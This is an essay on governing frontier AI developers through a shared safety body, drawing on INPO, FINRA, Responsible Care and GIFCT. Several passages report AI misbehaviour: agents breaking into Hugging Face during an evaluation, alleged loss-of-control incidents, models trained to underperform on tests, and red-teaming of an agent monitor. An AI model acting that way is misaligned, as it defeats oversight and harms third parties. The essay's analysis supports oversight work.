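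Zuckerberg argues that companies can act on their own without a shared body, because users will avoid models they cannot trust and a company whose model causes harm faces heavy liability. The Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking its rivals to do the same. A company that acts alone can start immediately, whereas one that waits for an agreement may use its rivals' hesitation as an excuse. Zuckerberg also wants more outside evaluators, of more kinds, according to Business Standard's *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Having varied evaluators is an advantage over a single authority, because every developer that relies on one standard test will miss any danger the test misses.

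His argument works best for harms that customers notice and courts can trace to one company. It works less well for accidents that harm people who never bought the product, or that cause more damage than the company could pay for. Liability can also come years after a product is released. In 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Both services were well over a decade old by then. Some developers would also find a delay harder to absorb than Meta would.

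Elon Musk's company xAI has no reported role in the planned authority. However, Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown and proposed that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals have the expertise to find flaws and a strong motive to look for them, and they could start without waiting for a new organisation to hire staff. But they would also learn about an unreleased product and could gain by exaggerating its dangers. A laboratory might also test a rival less strictly if that rival supplied its computing power. If five developers each released one model and tested all the others, they would need 20 sets of tests, compared with five at a common testing centre. Musk's proposal could still supplement such a centre.

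Open-weight developers have a different reason to want a say. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter, organised by Microsoft, defending open models. The signatories, who included Nvidia and Amazon and later OpenAI, argued that closed models are not inherently safe because attackers can breach or misuse them (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). However, a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release matters more for a capable open model than for a closed one. It would make little sense to exclude open-weight developers from the tests permanently, or to include them without giving them a part in writing the rules.

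### Rules of entry

A capability threshold admits companies according to what their models can do. Hassabis proposed using benchmarks this way, according to Fortune (2026). A capability threshold comes closest to measuring danger, but developers can train a model to do badly on a test, and benchmarks soon go out of date. The founders also have to decide whether the threshold should move. A fixed score would bring in more companies each year as capable models became cheaper to build. A score set relative to the best model would keep the body small, but a developer would lose its duties whenever rivals pulled ahead, even though its own model was as dangerous as before.

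A computing threshold uses the number of calculations that went into training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 frontier AI law uses 10²⁶. A common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

A model with 400 billion parameters takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 15 trillion units of text, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Developers can calculate this before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether the rules will apply. But a model with 30 billion parameters would take only 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same amount of text, and a developer might make it highly capable by training it on a larger model's answers. The computing threshold is best used to decide which models to examine first, and a capability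 test should be used to catch dangerous models below it.

Under open application, any company can join if it meets published conditions, such as accepting outside audits and reporting incidents. This is the best answer to the charge that the founders are running a cartel, as long as the founders do not judge the applications. An independent panel should decide within a set time, give reasons and allow an appeal. The conditions must also require real work, or companies will join only to improve their reputations.

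A body can also postpone its members' duties until certain rivals have joined. This protects early members from losing customers, but it can give a reluctant company a veto. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could not take effect until it was ratified by countries that accounted for at least 55% of the industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States, with about 36%, refused to ratify, the rest could reach 64% with Russia but only about 47% without it. The treaty then depended on Russia, which ratified it in late 2004 after winning European support for its entry to the World Trade Organization.

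Anthropic and OpenAI might want a month-long testing requirement to take effect only once Meta and xAI have joined. Meta could then block the requirement by not joining. If it instead took effect once any four of six developers had joined, no single company would have a veto. Duties that take little effort, such as reporting incidents, could begin at once.

### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

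Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that a platform can recognise material another has already found. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the founders turned GIFCT into a separate non-profit with its own staff. Other platforms could apply to join if they met conditions such as banning terrorist content and publishing transparency reports, but the founders kept control of the board.

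In 2024, WIRED described about two years of disputes inside GIFCT over money, admission and control. After Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, the company reportedly fell behind on its financial contribution but kept its board seat, which it gave up in 2024. TikTok had applied to join, but the board did not approve it, reportedly in part because of concerns about its Chinese ownership. These accounts rely partly on unnamed insiders, so the details need checking against GIFCT's annual reports and tax filings.

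The board may have had sound security reasons for keeping TikTok out. But TikTok competes with YouTube and Meta (formerly Facebook), so their votes would have looked self-interested regardless. Excluding TikTok also put the members at risk, because a terrorist video that stays up on TikTok can spread to their own platforms, and a company outside GIFCT has no direct access to the fingerprints that would help remove it.

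GIFCT's founders tied money, information and control too closely to founding status. X could reportedly contribute less and still help govern the organisation, while TikTok could not get the basic service. An AI safety body could avoid this by setting separate conditions for each benefit. It could send urgent warnings to any developer able to keep them secure, give its safety mark only to companies that passed an audit, and suspend the vote of any member more than 90 days late with its dues. A developer the others distrusted could then receive a warning about a dangerous flaw without seeing confidential reports or voting on the rules.

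### Dues and votes

Testing needs skilled staff and a lot of computing power, and the members have to share the cost. Suppose a body has three members and a budget of $90 million a year. The "value of staying" in the table is what each firm would lose by leaving, not counting the dues it would save. The firms and figures are invented.

| Firm | Revenue | Value of staying | Equal dues | Gain after equal dues | Dues by revenue | Gain after dues by revenue |
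|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $400bn | $60m | $30m | $30m | $80m | −$20m |
| Middle | $45bn | $100m | $30m | $70m | $9m | $91m |
| Small | $5bn | $20m | $30m | −$10m | $1m | $19m |

Small would do better to leave if dues were equal, and Large would do better to leave if dues were based on revenue. The members together value the body at $180 million, twice what it costs, so either departure would be due to the dues formula rather than the value of the body.

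Losing Large would do more damage than losing Small. If Small left under equal dues, the other two would each pay $45 million and still gain. If Large left under dues by revenue, Middle's dues would rise from $9 million to $81 million. If Large's absence also reduced the value of staying by a quarter, Middle would be paying $81 million for $75 million in value and would leave too, unless the body cut its budget.

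A cap on contributions can keep all three firms in the body. If no firm may pay more than half the budget, Large pays $45 million and the other two divide the rest by revenue, paying $40.5 million and $4.5 million. Large then gains $15 million, and the other two gain $59.5 million and $15.5 million. Charging by revenue from frontier models would also reduce Large's bill if most of its income came from elsewhere. But Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta do not disclose that revenue, and each would have a reason to attribute sales to other products.

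These sums are tiny for a company like Large, whose $80 million bill would be 0.02% of its revenue. A month's delay to an important model could cost far more. The quarrels at GIFCT suggest that rich companies will still fight over small bills, perhaps because managers resent paying for a competitor. Dues that seem unfair to members can also give a company an excuse to leave when its real objection is to a safety rule.

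If votes are proportional to revenue-based dues, Large has 89% of them and decides everything. If each firm has one vote, Middle and Small can together outvote the firm that pays 89% of the budget. Large may then threaten to withhold its dues, which would give it nearly as much influence as a majority of the votes would. Collecting dues a year in advance and keeping a reserve fund would weaken that threat.

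Voting shares can also be misleading. Under the capped dues, votes in proportion to payment would give Large 50%, Middle 45% and Small 5%. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, Large can pass it with either Middle or Small, but Middle and Small cannot pass it without Large. Large can therefore block anything, and Middle has no more power than Small despite having nine times as many votes. The Banzhaf index, one measure of voting power, counts how often a member's support is decisive among all the possible winning groups. It gives Large 60% of the power and the other two 20% each.

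One vote per firm is simpler and gives small members a reason to stay, but it needs a rule that treats companies under common ownership as one member. An AI body could instead divide its members into classes, with one for developers that supply computing to rivals, one for developers that rent it and one for open-weight developers. FINRA similarly reserves board seats for small, mid-sized and large brokerage firms, so that the largest firms cannot fill every industry seat. Requiring a majority in every class would protect each group, but Google would have a veto because it would be the only supplier among the authority's three sponsors.

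Independent directors can decide questions in which every member has a stake, such as whether to admit a competitor. Their independence depends on who appoints them, who can dismiss them and what other posts they hold. According to 李, the working group's possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Beth Barnes, who runs the AI testing organisation METR. Christiano's expertise could be valuable, but he should not rule on OpenAI's compliance while he holds that seat. Fixed terms would also help, by preventing members from removing a director over an unwelcome decision.

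The authority would probably work best with a combination of these rules. Member companies could have one vote each on the budget and general standards, while a board with an independent majority decided admissions and individual cases. Dues could follow revenue up to a cap. SiliconANGLE reports that Hassabis wants the private sector to provide most of the infrastructure, so members could pay part of their dues in computing power at an agreed market price. But if Google provided most of the machines, the authority would depend on Google to test Google's rivals. Buying capacity from at least two suppliers would reduce that dependence.

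### Signs that the membership is wrong

A body is probably too narrow if most serious accidents happen at companies outside it, or if customers move to those companies whenever its members delay a model. Another sign is that the companies it excluded set up a rival body. The White House accord could come to serve as a rival body for Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

A body may be too broad if every proposal passes easily and no member ever has to change a release. Repeated deadlock can mean that members joined with incompatible aims or that one class has too strong a veto. It helps to compare the votes with the dependence map. If companies that rent computing power always vote with their supplier, the body has fewer independent members than it lists.

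Founders who raise the entry threshold just as a rival is about to meet it, or who leave an application unanswered for a year, may be protecting themselves from competition. If a large member can stop paying its share and keep its vote, smaller members will reasonably conclude that the rules do not apply to everyone.

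## Inspecting members and backing the rules with penalties

A company will usually keep a costly safety rule if breaking it would cost more than it saved. Suppose the company saves g by skipping a test, has a chance p of getting caught, and loses L if that happens. Running the test is the better choice when

p × L > g

If skipping a month of testing is worth $400 million and the body catches half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed $800 million to deter a breach. If the body catches 90% of them, a penalty of about $445 million is enough.

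A voluntary body can't raise its penalties without limit, because a member can leave rather than pay. A company that expects to gain $500 million from its remaining years of membership will not stay to pay an $800 million fine. A body that wants to enforce very costly rules therefore has to make leaving expensive too. American nuclear operators and stockbrokers found ways to do this, while chemical makers tried for years to regulate themselves without it.

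### INPO and the nuclear operators

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because the companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could ruin them all.

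INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Some work for INPO and others are on loan from other operators. For about two weeks they watch the staff at work, examine equipment and interview people. The company has to answer each finding with a plan, and the next team checks whether the company carried it out. INPO also grades each plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO keeps its grades from the public, but at a closed annual meeting its president shows the chief executives how their plants compare. According to Rees, the executives cared a great deal about this ranking, partly because the people in the room understood what a poor grade meant.

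Poor grades also raise insurance premiums. The operators jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers the grades when it sets premiums and requires INPO membership. Federal rules oblige a plant's owner to carry property insurance, so a company that left INPO could have trouble keeping its licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also inspects every plant and can fine the owner or close the plant.

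INPO's early record at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how little inspection and peer pressure could do alone. Its inspectors recorded 431 shortfalls there in December 1985, including 141 in staff performance. The next month, INPO president Zack Pate wrote to the chairman of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator, that the company's standards were "unacceptably low", according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for operators' errors. An NRC document describes the operations staff as "generally complacent" about their duties.

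Neither the letter nor the fine changed enough. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down because control room operators had repeatedly slept on the job. That September, the NRC's chairman blamed sloppy management and told the company not to expect an early restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). Pate now criticised the company publicly, calling the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", as Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* reports.

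In January 1988, Pate attacked the company's management again, along with its revised plan to reorganise. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC and wrote that it raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned soon afterwards, and the chairman also left. The plant restarted in 1989 under new leaders.

Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the regulator behind it. INPO had identified the problem at least 15 months before the shutdown, but the company could ignore its warnings while the plant was running. Once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart, it could no longer risk INPO's opposition. Secrecy probably prolonged the problem, since customers and neighbours could not react to a warning they had never seen.

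American reactors became more reliable in INPO's first decade or so. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and operators earned more when their plants ran without interruption. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor vessel's lid, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed.

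The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which investigated the 2010 spill, wanted the oil and gas industry to copy parts of INPO. In *Safety is not proprietary*, it called for the industry to transform its safety culture and for more effective government oversight. Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, stresses that the commission meant self-policing to supplement government regulation.

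### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. Each company reported its own progress, and no outsider had to check the reports. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but in practice it relied on persuasion.

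Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using a federal register of toxic releases to study about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and line of business. Firms with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

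Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the firms that join have problems that are harder to fix. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger separated the effect of membership from a plant's own history by using the condition of the firm's other plants to help predict whether that plant was in the programme. This was possible because a company joins with all its plants at once. They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year.

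The two economists got a very different result for accidents. In a companion study, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas the neighbours bear much of the harm from routine pollution. The codes may have helped managers do only what already served their interests. If AI developers behave similarly, a body that doesn't enforce its rules could reduce failures that embarrass its members while doing little about harm to other people.

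In the mid-2000s, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require certification by outside auditors. Martina Vidovic, Neha Khanna and colleagues have since studied toxic releases and accidents before and after the change. Because certification became compulsory for all members at about the same time, there is no lasting group of uncertified members to study. Researchers have to compare members with non-members, and the two groups may have diverged for other reasons. The certificate also covers a company's management system rather than its emissions, so a plant can keep its certificate and still pollute heavily. Certification may not have fixed the programme's problems, and anyone citing these studies would do well to check their estimates for releases and accidents separately.

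### FINRA and the brokers

FINRA, Hassabis's model for an AI body, has much more power over its members. US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. A firm that resigns has to stop dealing with the public.

FINRA inspects firms with its own examiners, and can fine or expel them and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, over misleading information, system failures and other breaches. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably could not use such a power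 alone.

This system has failed badly at times. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, partly through a brokerage that FINRA and its predecessor supervised. An internal review in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned staff about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. FINRA's predecessor also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, which ran through an advisory business outside its authority. The SEC had authority over that business but also missed the fraud, despite repeated warnings.

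Punishment doesn't always remove offenders either. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 had a record of misconduct. About half of those whose misconduct was discovered lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. A penalty deters less when another member will hire the offender, or when a customer doesn't care about it.

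### Which conditions made rules hold

Among these bodies, only INPO and FINRA succeeded, in the limited sense that their members stayed and the rules changed how most of them behaved. The table compares them with Responsible Care before it introduced certification.

| Condition | INPO | Early Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the company inspects it | INPO staff and people on loan from other operators | No | FINRA's examiners |
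| A bad result costs the company something | Low ranking, higher premiums | Little beyond persuasion | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Leaving is very expensive | Loss of insurance, trouble with the licence | No | Loss of the right to deal with the public |
| A public agency can act if the body fails | NRC | Agencies enforced pollution law, but not the codes | SEC |

Both successes meet all four conditions, so these cases cannot show how well a body would do with only three. At Peach Bottom, INPO inspected and graded the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted, and the company gave way only after the NRC had acted. This is some evidence that a public agency is needed, though it comes from only one plant.

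Other features are each supported by only one case. INPO is the only evidence that ranking companies privately in front of one another's chief executives can work, and the only body with an insurance link. FINRA is the only evidence for formal fines and for a law that compels membership. A new body has good reason to copy the four shared conditions and can experiment more freely with the rest.

INPO's founders also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In 1979, most power companies had a monopoly in their own region and charged prices approved by a state commission. An engineer from Ohio who inspected a plant in Georgia could not use what he learned to take the Georgia company's customers. If the inspection forced an expensive repair, the company could often recover the cost from its customers.

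INPO survived the later arrival of competition. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and a large share of American reactors began to sell power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman found no decline in safety at reactors that moved to companies operating in these markets, and some signs of improvement. But operators still had few product secrets to protect, because electricity from one reactor is the same as electricity from another. AI developers have more to protect, since a new model's design and abilities are what a rival would most like to see.

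FINRA can inspect brokers that compete for the same customers, but its examiners work for FINRA, not for a rival firm. Large American accounting firms, by contrast, reviewed one another's audit work for about 25 years, and no major firm is known to have given another a failing report. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review just as the collapse of Enron, an Andersen client, was exposing Andersen's failures. In 2002, Congress replaced this system with a public oversight board for auditors of listed companies. The lack of competition among INPO's members therefore weakens the case for letting rivals inspect one another much more than it weakens the case for inspection itself.

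### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Amodei made the AI industry's most ambitious promise of inspection in an essay of 12 September 2026. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently, with desks, badges, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk teams. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and the company could remove sensitive details but not findings it merely disliked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

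The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that the evaluators' job was to check whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose its supervisors, decide how long they stay or what they may ask, or stop them from reporting to a regulator that can punish it.

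In negotiations over the details of the promise, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch evaluators work and forbidding anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

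The worry about leaks has some basis. METR's *Updates* record that attackers stole one of the evaluator's access keys in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Barring evaluators from moving freely between laboratories would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent them from comparing companies' practices, as INPO's inspectors routinely do.

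By 15 October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of its internal risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could demand narrow redactions but not veto findings, and METR could publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators had less favorable terms. SecureBio, which was reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons, needed approval to publish.

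Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was a less independent choice. Anthropic picked the consulting company Accenture and agreed to fund its work directly, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in the lead. The two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that no one should inspect a laboratory they have other significant business with. An evaluator that earns far more from selling a laboratory's products than from inspecting it has a reason to be lenient.

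According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and said the agreements support its commitments under the White House accord. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

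These projects are useful, but they fall well short of Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six has four months. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI has agreed not to hide information just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in an interview only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

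The arrangement still improves on earlier practice. METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo can now at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

The companies have also let outsiders find faults. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published the results in October 2026, after a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. It also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November.

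The embedded evaluators may see as much of daily practice as INPO's inspectors do, at least at Anthropic, but a bad report from them leads to no set penalty. AI evaluators also have yet to agree on what a safe model looks like, whereas INPO's inspectors know what a well-run control room looks like. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Until tests improve, inspectors can judge more reliably whether a company kept a promise than whether its model is safe, which makes the missing check on OpenAI's own rules more important.

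### Rivals testing one another's models

Anthropic and OpenAI have already tried cross-testing once. In August 2025, each published the results of running its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, Anthropic found examples of concerning behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models did less well against jailbreaks than on some other tests. Anthropic also judged two other OpenAI models to be at least as well aligned as its own, so the companies did more than criticise each other.

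Both companies had already released the models, and both had newer ones out by the time the results appeared. The exercise could therefore spread knowledge but not delay a dangerous release. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the tests, accusing it of breaking the terms of service by using Claude for competitive purposes. A company is hard to inspect if it can end the inspection by cutting off its rival's access.

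The two companies later worked on a firmer arrangement, which The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026. Early that year, they had negotiated a legally binding contract that would let each test the other's commercially available models but keep none of its data, according to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had concluded the deal before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Both companies declined to comment.

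A binding contract would prevent sudden withdrawal, but even a binding version of this one would have covered only models already on sale. Musk's proposal that rivals test models before release would close that gap, but the accountants' experience suggests that the tests might be lenient. Two companies that inspect each other every year can both benefit from leniency, since a harsh inspection would provoke another in return.

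A shared body could borrow staff from its members for inspections, as INPO does, to keep the expertise while reducing the risks of leniency and leaked product plans. Engineers from several laboratories would join a team led by the body's own employees, use the body's machines, and not work on competing products for some months afterwards. The team leader would sign the report, rather than a rival company.

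### Certified auditors

The planned Standards Authority would certify auditors, which can keep out incompetent ones but does much less to counter an auditor's wish to be rehired.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much this matters. Factories in a state scheme had to hire approved auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes how Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to randomly give about half of 473 factories a different system. The researchers assigned these factories' auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

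Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The regulator had approved the auditors in both groups, so approval alone had not made them honest. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

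The Standards Authority could copy this design. Members would pay into a common fund, the authority would assign auditors and set their fees, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. This would cost developers little more than hiring their own auditors. But measuring a model is harder than measuring smoke, so two honest auditors might get different results. The authority would therefore have to publish its methods before punishing anyone over such a difference.

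### What Amodei asked Congress to require

In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei argued that voluntary measures won't secure wide compliance and that the law must. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

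1. They would assess risks before releasing a model, and also when they start training one or using it internally. They would publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or outsiders with its authorisation, would test and audit them. The authorities could block release, training or internal use if a model posed unacceptable risks to society.
3. They would give independent evaluators access close to an employee's.
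4. They would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait.
5. The authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei's November proposal goes further than the one he made in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* limited the government's blocking power to the deployment of models and to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The November version also covers what happens inside the company. That matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before OpenAI had released the model.

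If Congress passed all five principles, AI developers would meet the four conditions that INPO and FINRA share. Outsiders would inspect every frontier company, a bad result could stop a model, no American developer could escape oversight by leaving a voluntary body, and a government agency would back the inspectors. Delaying a major model by a month would often cost a developer more than any fine a voluntary body could collect.

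Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing adjustable limits on how far an AI system could surpass humans. Developers would have to prove their safeguards at each step before moving to the next. The two did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently. Without a common measure, a company could pass its own test while exceeding every other company's limit.

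The following table shows how far the main promises and proposals had got by early December 2026.

| Promise or proposal | Progress |
|---|---|
| Employee-like access at Anthropic | Largely in place for six METR staff, with some areas closed to them |
| The same at OpenAI | Short projects on agreed questions |
| Cross-testing | One published round, in 2025; no confirmed repeat |
| Common certification of auditors | Not started |
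| Anthropic's delay to its next model | Start of main training moved from November to January 2027 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps develop more capable ones | On trial |
| Mandatory testing | No federal law |

Anthropic says it will delay training further if its safeguards aren't ready in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, so it will lose less than six full weeks of progress. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have begun training in November. Grande (2026) reports that both companies' leaders pointed to recent decisions to hold back models that did not meet their safety standards.

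Their rivals did not have to follow. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

### The case against state backing

A voluntary body can start sooner than Congress can pass a law. The power companies had INPO running within a year of Three Mile Island. Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act and that AI changes greatly in that time. A law that named particular tests in 2026 might require useless ones by 2028. If Congress left the details to an agency, the agency would also need time to hire experts, who can earn far more at the companies they would regulate. A voluntary body can also give lawmakers tested rules to adopt, as long as it doesn't become the reason for passing no law.

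A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is meant to control, or the largest firms in it. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly argues that the November proposals are rules for companies with large legal teams, which let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. Critics gained another argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted leaked and one of the company's lobbyists then promised revisions, including on whether federal rules would override state ones.

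The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, and the public is watching AI closely. That attention offers some protection now, but it may not last once the rules become routine. The alternative to a captured regulator may be a private body that the same companies run openly. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare most small firms. Amodei would also let states go further than the federal minimum, so capturing one agency would not be enough to control the rules.

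**Political control.** An official who can stop a model for safety reasons can also threaten to stop it for other reasons. Le Pogam calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, since Amodei worries at length about aligning AI and much less about the officials with power over it. Anthropic itself faces this risk, and has warned investors that its public positions could bring hostile treatment from the government. Amodei's June proposal tried to limit the danger by confining the blocking power to four listed risks and requiring safeguards against favouritism. Rules could also require an agency to publish its reasons, act on an outside assessment and defend an order quickly in court. These protections would slow the agency down, which is acceptable in routine cases but not in an emergency. A short emergency order that lapses unless a judge renews it would be a reasonable compromise.

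Companies can also comply with a law only on paper. The blogger thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk report requirement that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game, and accuses Anthropic of keeping one safety framework for California law and another for actual use. Public agencies miss problems too, as they did at Davis-Besse and with Madoff.

These objections are more about how to write the law than whether to have one. Early Responsible Care operated without a slow agency or political appointees, yet its members' plants polluted more than comparable ones. The better argument for waiting is that testing methods are still poor. Lawmakers could address this by first requiring access, honest reporting and outside inspection, then adding pass marks for models as the tests improve.

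### Penalties without a new law

Members could create some of the missing enforcement power by contract. Suppose each developer deposited $1 billion with a bank and agreed to lose some or all of it if an independent panel found that it had skipped a required test. A developer couldn't avoid the penalty by leaving, because the bank would hold the money until any case had ended. With a 90% chance of detection, the deposit could deter a breach worth up to $900 million to the developer. American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the harm done, so the members would have to tie the sums to a plausible estimate of the damage. A flat deposit would also burden Anthropic or OpenAI much more than Google.

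Insurers and customers could add pressure, as they do in nuclear power. A bank or hospital might buy only from developers that had passed an inspection. Pressure from insurers would be harder to copy, because frontier developers, unlike nuclear operators, don't have to buy insurance, and the richest could cover many losses themselves. Developers can also be sued under existing law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a court may take years to decide it.

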